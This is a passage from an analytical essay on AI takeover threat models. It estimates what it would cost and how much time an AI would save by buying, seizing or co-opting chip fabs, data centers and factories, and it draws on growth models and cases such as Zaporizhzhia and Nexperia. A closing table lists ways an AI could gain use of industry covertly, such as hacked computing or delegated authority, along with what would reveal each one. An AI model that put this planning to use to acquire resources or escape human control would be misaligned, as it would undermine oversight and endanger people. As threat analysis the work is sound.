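Someone who bought all of TSMC at a fair price would collect its profits and could sell the shares later. The extra $1.4 trillion would therefore become a real cost to an AI only if the AI used the fabs for itself instead of for paying customers, or if those customers left. An AI that needed only some of the output could order chips instead. A tenth of TSMC's sales at the pace of early 2026 comes to about $15 billion a year.

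Economists distinguish average *q*, which is calculated from accounts and share prices, from marginal *q*, the value that one more dollar of plant would add. A newcomer without TSMC's skill and customers could have a marginal *q* far below 1, so building a second TSMC for $363 billion would not necessarily create a company worth $1.9 trillion. At the end of 2024, Intel's shares and debt were worth about $137 billion, while its plant had originally cost roughly $200 billion. Buying Intel, one of the world's few makers of advanced chips, would then have been cheaper than copying its buildings and machines, because investors doubted that it could use them profitably. That bargain disappeared the following year, when Intel's share price rose by more than 80%.

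### A year of spending against everything already installed

Fortune reported in October that Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Some of that money is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

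TSMC plans capital expenditure of up to $64 billion in 2026, up from $40.9 billion in 2025. In October it raised its sales growth forecast to 44% but left the budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It had spent $26.8 billion by the end of June, more than twice its depreciation for those six months, so most of the money was going into expansion. Reaching $64 billion would take another $37 billion in the second half of the year.

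At $64 billion a year, TSMC could pay to rebuild its plants in 5.7 years. At its 2025 rate it would have needed almost nine. Adding the four cloud companies gives a combined budget of $804 billion a year, which can be set against the cost of each size of copy:

- One fab cluster with a gigawatt of computing and its power, at $98 billion to $341 billion, equals between six weeks and five months of spending.
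- The whole AI chip and data-center chain, at $1.3 trillion to $5.5 trillion, equals 1.6 to 6.8 years. At the 2025 rate it would have been 2.9 to 12 years.
- A national industrial economy, at $20 trillion to $100 trillion, equals 25 to 124 years. The United States as a whole invests roughly $6 trillion a year, and would need between 3 and 17 years.

Five companies already have budgets large enough to pay for a second set of AI hardware within a few years, and they are spending most of that money on roughly that kind of equipment. This comparison doesn't account for how fast suppliers could deliver the hardware.

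The budgets matter for another reason, which is that most AI hardware is new. Suppose spending on computers grows by a fraction *g* each year and each computer lasts *L* years. Then the share of all working hardware, by cost, that was new in the past year is:

share = (1 − *r*) / (1 − *r*^*L*), where *r* = 1 / (1 + *g*)

If spending were flat and computers lasted five years, the past year's purchases would make up 20% of the money spent on computers still in use. The four cloud companies' spending is growing by about 80% in 2026. If computer spending had grown that fast for several years, the share would be 47% with five-year lifetimes, or 54% with three-year lifetimes. Newer chips also do more work per dollar. If each dollar also bought 30% more computing power every year, 58% of the world's AI computing power would be less than a year old, assuming five-year lifetimes.

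Another year of growth at that pace would add about 1.4 times the computing power installed at the start of the year. An AI that captured every existing AI chip but couldn't get new ones could therefore be behind within a year if an opponent kept the fabs and the money to use them. If the fabs stopped for everybody, the captured chips would be worth more. Most would keep working at first because they were so new. In the same example, with five-year lifetimes, 73% of them by cost would still work after three years, and none after five.

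Fabs last longer than the chips they make, but TSMC's equipment is changing quickly too. The book value of its machinery rose 58% in the first six months of 2026, from NT$1.44 trillion to NT$2.27 trillion, as TSMC finished installing equipment it had bought earlier. An AI that seized the fabs in January would have missed much of the equipment in place by June. For an AI planning to keep growing, control over what is ordered next and who receives it may be worth more than any one data center.

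### What control of a company costs

Controlling a company usually takes just over half the votes. Shareholders rarely sell a controlling stake at the market price, so bidders often pay 20% to 40% more. At a 30% premium, half of TSMC would cost $1.2 trillion ($1.85 trillion × 0.5 × 1.3), more than three times the cost of rebuilding all its plants. At the same premium, half of Microsoft would have cost $2.6 trillion in mid-October, and half of Duke Energy $55 billion at the end of 2024.

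Buying gradually avoids the premium only for a while, because the purchases push up the price and large investors have to disclose their stakes. In the United States, this rule generally applies to anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares. In 2022, Elon Musk missed the deadline for disclosing his Twitter stake. He then agreed to buy the company for about $44 billion, a 38% premium over the price just before the stake became public. The American securities regulator later alleged that the delay had saved him at least $150 million. At a company the size of Microsoft, though, an investor could spend up to $200 billion before reaching 5%.

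Control of a company can take less money when an owner's share of the votes is larger than their share of the company. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but casts around 60% of the votes, because his founder's shares carry ten votes each. An AI could not easily buy this power, since those shares generally turn into ordinary ones when the holder sells them, so it would need Zuckerberg's cooperation instead. Chains of companies have a similar effect. Someone who owns 51% of a holding company that owns 51% of a manufacturer controls the manufacturer with about 26% of the money.

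An investor needs little money to influence a company if it can persuade other shareholders to vote with it. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil and got three of its candidates onto the board, because large pension and index funds voted for them. Three directors were not a majority, and Engine No. 1 could not have ordered the company to do anything.

Some owners will not sell at any price, and governments can block sales by those who would. A foundation can acquire enough preference shares in ASML, the lithography company, to block a hostile takeover. In 2018 the American president blocked Broadcom's $117 billion bid for the chip designer Qualcomm on national security grounds. A bid for TSMC, on which Taiwan's economy and much of the world's electronics depend, would surely draw the same scrutiny. The authorities would therefore probably not allow the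 $1.2 trillion purchase.

### Which cost gaps are real

A newcomer would have far less money than it needs to build or buy these facilities. One of the biggest thefts on record, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, brought in about $1.5 billion. An AI would have to repeat it 65 times to afford the cheapest fab cluster and data center, and 800 times to buy half of TSMC. It could also earn money, but income on that scale would be hard to miss. The gap nearly disappears for an AI that people have put in charge of a large company's investments, because Microsoft alone plans to spend more in 2026 than the low estimate for that cluster.

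Whether building is cheaper than buying depends on the asset. Reproducing TSMC's plants and ten years of its research would cost a quarter of what the company is worth, while power plants can be cheaper to buy than to build. An AI with plenty of money might sensibly buy its electricity supply and build its own fabs, if it could learn to run them. The difficulty of acquiring that know-how and the years that construction takes would push it toward buying a chip company instead, but a comparison of asset prices leaves out both.

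The cost depends most on whether the AI pays at all, since co-opting or seizing a company would avoid its whole price. But an AI that took TSMC this way would gain less than the company's market value suggests. Most of that value is expected profit from customers such as NVIDIA and Apple, who might stop paying once they learned that an AI was running the fabs. The AI would then be left with facilities that cost $363 billion to rebuild and, if the engineers stayed, know-how that might cost another $90 billion to $270 billion to develop.

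## How much time would a captured head start save?

If robots and computers could do all the work, every tenfold increase in the industrial capital an AI starts with would save it about four years of growth. An AI with $100 billion of factories that could copy themselves would need 10.5 years to match the roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets in the US economy, while one that had captured $1 trillion of such factories would need 6.6 years. These figures depend on the self-reproduction rate, which is the fastest a set of productive assets can grow per year if its owner reinvests all the output.

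### How fast automated industry could copy itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimated this rate in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts. He started from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others. The entry for steel, for example, shows how much ore, coal and electricity goes into each dollar of steel. Binder then added figures for how much equipment each sector needs and how fast that equipment wears out.

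If people consume nothing and the economy doesn't trade, each good has only three uses:

output = amount used up in making other goods + amount that replaces worn-out equipment + *r* × amount already in use as equipment

The last term is new equipment, and *r* is the rate at which the stock of equipment grows. Only one mix of industries satisfies all 398 equations with the same *r*, and that *r* is the self-reproduction rate.

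With free labor and plants staffed around the clock, Binder found that capital grows at a rate of 0.85 a year. Replacing the free labor with $30,000 robots and rented computing power lowers the rate to 0.79. Doubling the cost of mining and fuel, to allow for poorer deposits and cleaner energy, lowers it to 0.70. Average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings lower it to 0.59. At that rate, capital grows by 80% a year and doubles in 1.2 years.

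The rate rises to 0.95 if every plant runs all 168 hours of the week without stopping for maintenance. It falls to 0.32 if plants have round-the-clock staffing but people consume part of the output. Binder's $30,000 robot price is a guess about mass production, and today's humanoids cost far more. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, before any allowance for mining costs or delays.

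Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar got a doubling time of about a year by two cruder methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value in 2022 for each dollar of physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running the factories day and night under better management would shorten that to a year or less. They also calculated that a $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. They lengthened this to one or two years because new factories are slow and expensive to build, then halved it because AI would replace the engineers and managers.

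This is weaker support for Binder's estimate than it seems. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and they trust the second method less than the first. They also call their work a rough research note, and near the end they put the initial doubling time at "a few years".

### From starting capital to years

Suppose an AI starts with capital *K*₀, reinvests everything it makes and receives *I* dollars of extra equipment a year from outside. Its capital *K* then grows at the rate

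d*K*/d*t* = *rK* + *I*

The right-hand side equals *r*(*K* + *I*/*r*), so the sum *K* + *I*/*r* grows exponentially at rate *r*. After *t* years it is (*K*₀ + *I*/*r*)*e*^(*rt*), and subtracting *I*/*r* gives the AI's capital:

*K*(*t*) = (*K*₀ + *I*/*r*)*e*^(*rt*) − *I*/*r*

Without outside investment, *K*(*t*) is *K*₀*e*^(*rt*), and reaching a target *K*\* takes ln(*K*\*/*K*₀)/*r* years. The table shows the results for a target of $50 trillion.

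| Starting capital | Years at *r* = 0.32 | Years at *r* = 0.59 | Years at *r* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 26.6 | 14.4 | 9.0 |
| $100 billion | 19.4 | 10.5 | 6.5 |
| $1 trillion | 12.2 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| $10 trillion | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| **Saved by each tenfold increase** | **7.2** | **3.9** | **2.4** |

Each tenfold increase saves ln(10)/*r* years, whatever the target. Lowering the target to $20 trillion, the low estimate for copying American industry, cuts 1.6 years from every entry in the middle column but leaves the saving per tenfold increase at 3.9 years.

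The same arithmetic turns the cost gap between building and capturing into time. Rebuilding the whole AI chip and data-center chain would cost $1.3 trillion to $5.5 trillion. At *r* = 0.59, an AI that captured it would be 4.3 to 6.8 years ahead of one that started with a single $100 billion cluster. Slower growth makes captured capital more valuable, because the AI would need longer to build the same amount itself.

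A steady flow of investment can replace a large starting stock. In the formula, *I* dollars a year are worth as much as *I*/*r* dollars at the start, so $59 billion a year is worth as much as $100 billion of factories. TSMC and the four big cloud companies plan to spend up to $804 billion in 2026. An AI that started with nothing and received that much suitable equipment every year would reach $50 trillion in about six years. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies a similar formula to the US economy. Diverting 13% of GDP, about what Americans invest in physical capital, would double total output in about five years, and diverting 0.1% would double it in about twelve.

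All these times assume that the AI is catching up to a fixed amount of capital. If people automated their own industry too, the AI would gain on them only at the difference between the two growth rates. Suppose people's capital grew at 0.32 a year because they consumed part of the output, while the AI's grew at 0.59. Starting from $100 billion, the AI would need 23 years to catch up, and if both grew at 0.59 it never would. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) applies the same logic to rival countries, noting that a two-year head start means four times the production when output doubles every year. An AI whose opponents had also automated their industry would therefore have a much stronger reason to capture industry than the table suggests.

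### Where the formula breaks down

The formula gives $10 billion of capital the same growth rate as $10 trillion, but a small collection of factories can't copy itself if it lacks some of the machines it needs. Forethought argues that a single robot probably couldn't build another, while a large set of factories making parts for one another's machines might. At Arizona prices, $10 billion would pay for less than half of one leading fab, and a $100 billion collection would leave out most of the firms that supply a fab.

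Until the set was complete, an AI would have to buy the missing parts from people. Its growth would depend on its income and their willingness to sell, and the self-reproduction rate wouldn't apply. The cost of the smallest complete set is unknown. If it were $1 trillion, an AI with $100 billion could not start reproducing the set by itself, so it could not reach $50 trillion in 10.5 years that way. It might need a smaller set if it used older kinds of chips, which don't need ASML's most advanced machines.

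The captured capital also has to be the right kind. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction makes up 19.5% of output and machinery 17.1%, compared with 4.7% and 1.1% in the United States today. Data centers make up only 0.5% of that economy's output, but $3.5 trillion of the $5.5 trillion in the high estimate for the AI supply chain. An AI that captured that chain would have far more computers than it needed and very few machine tools, so the estimated saving of 4.3 to 6.8 years is too high. Capturing firms that make steel, excavators and lathes would speed up its growth more.

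Chip production may also grow much more slowly than the rest of industry. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a LessWrong post by an engineer at an American Samsung fab, starts from a forecast that capacity for advanced chips will grow by 14% a year. The engineer estimates that AI able to do all white-collar work at ten times human speed would raise this to only 17–18%, even with humanoid robots. Fabs already run automatically except for maintenance and repairs, so robots would replace few workers. Engineers also have to find defects by running real wafers through thousands of steps, and a single run can take months. ASML's machines also take four or five months to assemble.

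The engineer calls the growth estimate a guess, but TSMC's recent record is consistent with its starting point of 18% a year. The original cost of TSMC's plant and equipment grew by about 16% a year between the start of 2025 and mid-2026, during an enormous boom in demand. At 18% a year, a tenfold increase in chipmaking capacity would take 14 years instead of 3.9. Capturing existing fabs would then save an AI far more time than Binder's average rate implies.

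A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* on LessWrong raised the same problem. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for slow deliveries by expanding the industry further. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of the model's larger sectors. The model has a serious gap here, because its tables record average spending by sector and can't show whether ten times the money would get ten times as many machines out of ASML and its suppliers.

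Binder's rate also assumes full automation, with robots and computers doing every job from mining to maintenance. Binder argues that a few exceptions would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers displaced from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. That is plausible for a country that wants to automate, but an AI acting against people's wishes could not count on them to take the remaining jobs, and production would stop if nobody did them.

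*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Grilo, 2026) comments that Binder's analyses show such rapid growth is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. The table has the same limitation. It gives the time an AI would need after full automation but leaves out the time needed to reach full automation.

### Why reusing old capital saves so little in Binder's model

The American economy could not grow at anything like 80% a year at first, because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. To see how long it would take to shift that mix, Binder imagined a planner who decides how much each of 71 sectors produces and invests. The planner keeps people's consumption at or above today's level and puts the rest of the output into growth.

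Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the economy makes so little of them today. Utilities grow most slowly because power plants and grids need a lot of equipment and already make up a large part of the economy. Binder uses energy as the best single measure of the economy's size because every industry needs it. With plausible construction delays and savings rates, energy output doubles in roughly four to five years, and the next doubling is faster. For example, if the planner invests half of GDP and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later.

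Binder then let the planner demolish any of the $50 trillion of existing fixed assets and reuse the materials, machines and buildings. This made energy output double at most a few months sooner, even when the planner could recover an unrealistically large share of the assets' value. Most existing capital makes things people need, so the planner can't take it without lowering living standards. Much of the rest, such as housing, would be of little use for building factories.

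Binder's planner already commands the whole economy, including every steel mill and power plant and their output, so the few months are only the extra gain from taking things apart, not the full value of capture. An AI outside the economy that started with $100 billion of self-copying factories, growing at *r* = 0.59, would have only about $1.4 trillion of them after 4.5 years. By then the planner would have doubled the energy output of the United States.

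This finding suggests that an AI that had captured the economy would speed up growth very little by scrapping shops and houses, but a lot by keeping the mines, mills and factories running and redirecting their output. The model doesn't cover an AI that lets living standards fall. That would free more electricity, steel and factory space than Binder's planner can use, although the houses would still be poor material for factories.

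### Robots from car factories

Capturing car factories might give an AI a head start in making robots. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimated that converted car factories could make about a billion humanoid robots a year, perhaps in under five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kilograms in total at 1,500 kilograms each. If conversion wastes half of that capacity, the same factories could make 840 million robots a year at about 80 kilograms each, which Todd rounds up to a billion.

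Todd calculated that without car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year. On these figures, the existing factories would save at least 12 years. But Todd also guesses that superintelligent AI could speed up a build-out by two to ten times. That would shorten the 17 years to between 1.7 and 8.5, leaving much less time to save.

Weight is a poor guide to what a factory can make, and Todd acknowledges that a particular part, such as a sensor, could hold up production. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), identifies one such part, the high-precision reducer, a gear that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The world's entire current supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, though that is still about 30 times the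 roughly 16,000 made in 2025. Reducer production should be much easier to scale up than chip production because it doesn't require clean rooms or nanometer precision.

Denain and Rivière considered what would happen if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027. They judged that production could clearly reach 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 million to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would need unusual luck. Todd's billion is a hundred times the top of the plausible range, and two more years would not close that gap at the growth rates they found in past emergencies. In one of the fastest cases, American fighter plane production during the Second World War, annual growth rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. At that higher rate, annual production of 10 million robots would reach 78 million after two years.

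Their forecast may be too low for a world with very capable AI, because it assumes that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion and leaves out robots that help build other robots. Binder's model includes that feedback and projects a total of more than 20 million robots in use around the fourth year, which is broadly in line with yearly production in the millions. Todd's figure of a billion robots a year is much harder to reconcile with either estimate.

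The time saved by capturing a plant also depends on the country. According to Denain and Rivière, converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months, while building a new one takes two years or more. Chinese builders can put up a new factory in 6 to 9 months, so capturing a plant there would save almost no time. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and between 40,000 and 120,000 people to run them. An AI would therefore need a large human workforce to make its first few million robots, whether it captured the factories or built them.

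## What still works after a fab, factory or power plant is seized?

The time an AI would save by capturing industry depends on how much the captured plants keep producing. Even undamaged machines can stand idle after a change of control because something they need from outside stops arriving. Europe's largest nuclear power plant has generated no electricity for more than four years under Russian occupation. Each half of Nexperia, a chipmaker that split in two after the Dutch government intervened in 2025, seems to have kept between 55% and 80% of its earlier business. Nobody has yet seized an advanced fab, so the evidence for fabs of that kind is mostly what TSMC and ASML say would happen.

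### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

Russian forces have held the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine since March 2022. Its six reactors have a combined capacity of 5.7 gigawatts, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator considers licence for Zaporizhzhia unit 3* (2026). That would be enough for about four gigawatts of servers and their cooling. At the price of the newest American reactors, a new plant of that size would cost $91 billion. Russia took the plant without paying to build it, but all six reactors shut down in 2022 and none has restarted.

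A lack of expertise doesn't explain this, since Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, runs reactors of the same general type at home. But Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said the plant's workforce had at first dropped from around 10,000 to 3,000 or fewer, according to the Kyiv Independent. By mid-2024 it had risen to about 5,000, with 800 jobs still open. The plant told the IAEA that it had enough qualified people for reactors that were shut down, but the agency could not confirm this because its experts could not talk freely to the control-room staff.

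The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant lacks the cooling water and reliable grid connection it needs to run its reactors. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in 2023 left it without enough water to cool six operating reactors, according to the IAEA's *Update 297* (2025). Wells dug since then supply enough only for reactors that stay shut down. Ten power lines served the site before the war, but only one was working by June 2025.

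The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant used to supply electricity and now consumes it, because even shut reactors need power for their safety systems. On November 25, 2026, the plant lost its outside supply for the 28th time and ran on diesel generators for eleven days, until a local ceasefire allowed repairs to a power line. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026) reports that the operators turned off the heating to save fuel, although temperatures were below zero.

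Some of the lost output is due to caution about the war. In June 2025 Grossi said he and Rosatom's director general shared a "common view" that restarting would be inadvisable in the military situation at the time. Russia's regulator has licensed three of the reactors anyway, and the operators expect a license for a fourth in March 2027, though they say this won't guarantee a restart. Peace would make it possible to rebuild the power lines, but it would not refill the reservoir.

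### Nexperia and its Chinese plants

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips, such as transistors and diodes, for cars and many other products. Before the split, it made wafers in Germany and Britain and sent many of them to Dongguan, China, for packaging and testing.

At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government used Cold War emergency powers to take control of Nexperia's Dutch operations. The Netherlands then suspended the chief executive and put Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator, according to Lawfare. On October 4 China banned exports of certain products from Nexperia's Chinese plants, as the company confirmed in *Update on company developments*. Later that month the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the Chinese unit had refused to pay, according to Bloomberg's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led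 to Supply Break With China* (2025).

The Chinese plants then had too few wafers to package, and the Dutch headquarters had wafers but could not use those plants to package them. Control of the parent company's votes had not brought control of the Chinese plants. Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts and recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses, or 58% of its 2025 revenue, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

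Nexperia as a whole had revenue of $2.06 billion in 2024, an average of $515 million a quarter. The part outside China took in $300.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to IO+'s *Nexperia remains profitable without its Chinese division* (2026), and $355.6 million in the second, according to Nexperia (2026). Those figures are 58% and 69% of the company's 2024 quarterly average. The number of chips sold may have recovered less than revenue, because several makers of similar chips were raising their prices.

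The best figure for Nexperia's Chinese half is the company's own claim that it delivered over 40 billion chips in 11 months, reported in the state newspaper China Daily (Zhang, 2026, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*). Before the split, Nexperia shipped more than 110 billion products a year. The head of the Chinese unit said about 70% of shipments had come from the Dongguan plant, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, while Bloomberg put the plant's share at about half. At those shares, the plant would have shipped 71 billion or 50 billion chips in 11 months, so 40 billion is 57% or 79% of the earlier level. Similarly, an unnamed source cited by the trade site SemiMedia put the plant at 60–70% of capacity in early 2026. Some of that output came from stored wafers and wafers that customers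 supplied.

Both halves of Nexperia recovered by finding substitutes. The Chinese unit worked with Chinese manufacturers to make 12-inch wafers, which are larger than those it used to get from Europe. China Daily calls this mass production, but the unit's head told Yicai Global that it had reached only "risk production", an early stage before full volume, in July and August 2026. The Dutch-run half expanded its own plants and hired outside manufacturers. The two were still separate in November 2026, though the Dutch-run half's interim chief executive said they could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

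Conditions for recovery were unusually good. No fighting damaged the plants, the chips were simple, and each half could turn to other companies willing to work with it. Both still lost a large part of their business for months.

### What a captured fab would need

An advanced fab has fewer possible substitutes. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because an invasion would leave its fabs inoperable. He said the fabs depended on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, engineering software and diagnosis. According to press reports in 2024, ASML assured Dutch officials that it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. TSMC had an interest in making its fabs sound useless after an invasion, since that might help deter one, but what happens at fabs in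 peacetime supports much of Liu's account.

Chipmakers pay ASML large sums for maintenance, probably because their own staff can't do it. A fab can also depend heavily on a single gas supplier, as TSMC's ruined wafers in Arizona show. Software takes time to replace, even for simple chips. Nexperia's Chinese unit lost access to the headquarters' systems and data in October 2025 and did not complete an independent system until the following May, according to Zhang. Fabs also need an uninterrupted power supply. After a winter storm led to the shutdown of Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the company needed more than a month to restore normal production, even though it still had its engineers and suppliers.

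How long a captured fab kept running would depend on how many of its inputs had only one source. Suppose it needs *n* inputs that nobody else can supply, and each has a probability *p* of running out or breaking beyond local repair in any month. If these problems are independent and any one of them stops production, the chance that the fab is still running after *t* months is

(1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

With *p* at 1%, the fab would have a 74% chance of still running after six months if it had five such inputs, and a 5% chance if it had 50. The 1% is invented, and stocks of parts and chemicals would delay the first failures. A captor could also keep some machines running longer by taking parts from other machines. But the formula shows why Nexperia's recovery is a poor guide to what would happen at TSMC. Each half of Nexperia had to replace only one or two stages of production, and other companies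 already knew how to do that work.

This also limits the value of knowing how to run a fab. An AI with the knowledge of every TSMC engineer could diagnose a worn part immediately, but it would still need a replacement and somebody to install it.

### How fast a captured data center would shrink

A data center would lose capacity more gradually, because the loss of one processor doesn't stop the others for long. In 2024 Meta reported on 54 days of training its Llama 3 model with 16,384 graphics processors. Problems with the processors or their memory caused 58.7% of the run's 419 unexpected interruptions. Those roughly 246 faults affected at most 1.5% of the processors, which would be at most about 10% a year at the same rate.

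The share of processors that fail for good is lower, since some work again after a reset. Meta didn't report how many, so the estimates below use 10% a year as a high rate and a third of that as a low one. If the failure rate *λ* stays constant, the share still working after *t* years without spares is

*e*^(−*λt*)

The result also depends on whether anyone is there to do repairs. Each server in Meta's cluster held eight processors. A technician could take the working processors out of a broken server and use them to replace dead ones in other servers. Without a technician, in the worst case, one dead processor disables the whole server, which makes the effective failure rate eight times as high.

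| Failure rate and repairs | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rate, technicians reuse good processors | 97% | 90% | 85% |
| High rate, technicians reuse good processors | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| Low rate, no repairs | 77% | 45% | 26% |
| High rate, no repairs | 45% | 9% | 2% |

The rows without repairs are pessimistic, because a server can often keep working with seven processors. All four rows leave out failures of equipment that many servers share, such as pumps, network switches and transformers, and any increase in failures as the processors age. The estimates also assume that the power stays on, but most data centers store only enough generator fuel for a few days.

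A captured data center with a small repair crew could probably run for years. A captor that couldn't buy newer processors would have good reason to run the old ones past the usual five years, until they broke.

The captor would fall behind its opponents much faster than its processors failed. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the pace of the current boom, a captured cluster that lost 10% of its processors a year would have 38% of its original share of the total after one year and 14% after two.

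### Whether conquest pays

Political scientists have debated the same question about whole countries. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied twentieth-century occupations, including Germany's in both world wars, Japan's empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He found that ruthless invaders could put down opposition and compel an industrial society to work for them. This challenged the usual view that conquering a modern nation didn't pay because its people would strike, sabotage the factories and work slowly. He thought a conquered economy could conservatively be counted as worth half as much to the conqueror as a committed ally's.

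In Binder's growth model, an AI that lost half the value of what it captured would be set back only one doubling time, or about 1.2 years. But that holds only if the surviving half can still copy itself, which Liberman's estimate doesn't show.

Brooks (1999) raised two objections to this evidence in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*. First, Liberman studied only countries that an invader had occupied firmly enough to exploit, and these may be the countries least likely to resist. For example, France fell quickly in 1940 and was then fairly easy to control, while Britain fought off invasion and might have been much harder to exploit if it had lost. Second, the only case after the Second World War, Soviet control of Eastern Europe, is the weakest. The Soviet Union took a lot from East Germany at first, but by 1988 it was subsidizing its Eastern European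 allies by about $17 billion a year, according to a report that shocked the Soviet premier.

Brooks accepted that a ruthless conqueror might suppress resistance, but argued that changes in production had made advanced countries less worth conquering even if nobody resisted. Companies now make different parts of one product in several countries, so an invader who takes a car transmission factory may not get the engine or body plants. To use the factory fully, the invader has to build the missing plants, convert others or buy the parts on the open market. Foreign customers will also look for safer suppliers, and the factory's owners abroad will stop investing in it. Many machines are also worth much less without the people trained to run and service them.

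These arguments were deductive, and Brooks granted that no single one was decisive. Nexperia is a partial test of them. Its Chinese half had to develop a new source of wafers, and its plant in Wuxi began trial production of models that Nexperia usually makes in Malaysia and the Philippines. Industry insiders told Yicai Global that competitors had probably taken some of the Chinese half's market share, and TechNode reported that the Dutch-run half gained business from customers who wanted a supply chain independent of China. The costs Brooks predicted were real, but for simple chips they were not large enough to make either half worthless.

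Liberman's accounts also leave out economic sanctions by outside countries and the cost of the war itself. That was reasonable for his question, but it limits what his findings imply for chipmaking, because outsiders' refusal to sell parts or service would probably be the main problem for anyone who seized an advanced fab. Liberman and Brooks could therefore both be right about TSMC, since an invader might be able to force the company's engineers to work and still be unable to make chips.

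### An AI with the knowledge but without the hands

Several of Brooks's arguments apply less to a very capable AI than to a human invader. Brooks thought that some skilled people would flee, that investors would not risk money under a ruler who might confiscate it, and that a conqueror would find it hard to tell whether a researcher was thinking or shirking. An AI that could do the research and engineering itself would have little need for those researchers or investors. This assumes the AI has the practical know-how, and experts disagree about how easily an AI could acquire it.

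The argument about dispersed production still applies in full, because a seized plant needs supplies from outside as well as expertise. Russia had the expertise to run Zaporizhzhia, but expertise did not replace the reservoir or the power lines. Nexperia's Chinese managers had a working factory but too few wafers. An AI could help to design substitutes faster than people can, which might shorten delays like the roughly ten months that Nexperia's Chinese half needed to reach risk production. Someone would still have to make the substitutes, and the owners of the necessary factories could refuse.

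Liberman's findings are hard to apply to an AI because the occupiers he studied had soldiers and police who could arrest strikers. He also argued that people in modern societies are easier to coerce because most no longer grow food and must work or starve. An AI that had only broken into a fab's control software would have no such power over a technician who stayed at home. To coerce workers, it would need robots, human allies or a government acting for it. With enough of that help, its position would be closer to that of the invaders Liberman studied. It might then get more out of a captured population than they did, because it could monitor far more people at once, and Liberman regarded surveillance technology as an advantage for conquerors.

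The captors in these cases also had a home economy to draw on. Nazi Germany had its own mines and factories, Rosatom had a national nuclear industry, and Nexperia's Chinese half could turn to Chinese manufacturers. An AI seizing its first fab would have no home economy unless a country took its side. The fab would depend on suppliers elsewhere, and people would still decide what those suppliers sold and to whom.

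A captor would depend less on outside suppliers if it seized more of the supply chain, and if it held the whole chain it would need none. A fab is more useful to a captor that also holds the chemical plants, the power stations and ASML's workshops. Partial seizures therefore give the least return for the effort, but a seizure large enough to avoid the supply problem would have to cover several countries at once, including Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. It would also need the cooperation or forced labor of far more people, because there are not yet nearly enough robots to replace them.

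## Could an AI gain the use of existing industry without seizing it?

An AI that gained the use of a fab without seizing it would avoid most of the supply problems that follow a seizure, because the owners, engineers and suppliers would carry on as before. It could gain access by paying as a customer, taking on authority that owners delegate, working through a government, or using computers without permission. People and companies already do all four. Whoever grants access in the first three ways can take it back, at least until that becomes too expensive.

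| Channel | Cost to the AI | Consent needed | What it gives | How people withdraw it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying as a customer | Market price | Seller | Use | Refuse the next order or cancel for breach | Identity checks, bank records, deliveries |
| Delegated authority | Almost none | Owners and managers | Control of operations | At any time in law, more slowly in practice | Audits, odd orders, missing output |
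| Government programs | Little money, much political support | Officials, lawmakers, sometimes courts | Control over many firms | Elections, court rulings, budget cuts | Public debate, unless the program is secret |
| Unauthorized computing | Skill and a little money | Nobody | Temporary use of computers | Disconnect the machines | Logs, power use, slow servers |

Using computers without authorization is close to seizing them, because the owner of a hacked server hasn't agreed to its use. But the owner keeps paying for the server's electricity and repairs until somebody notices the intrusion.

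### Paying as a customer

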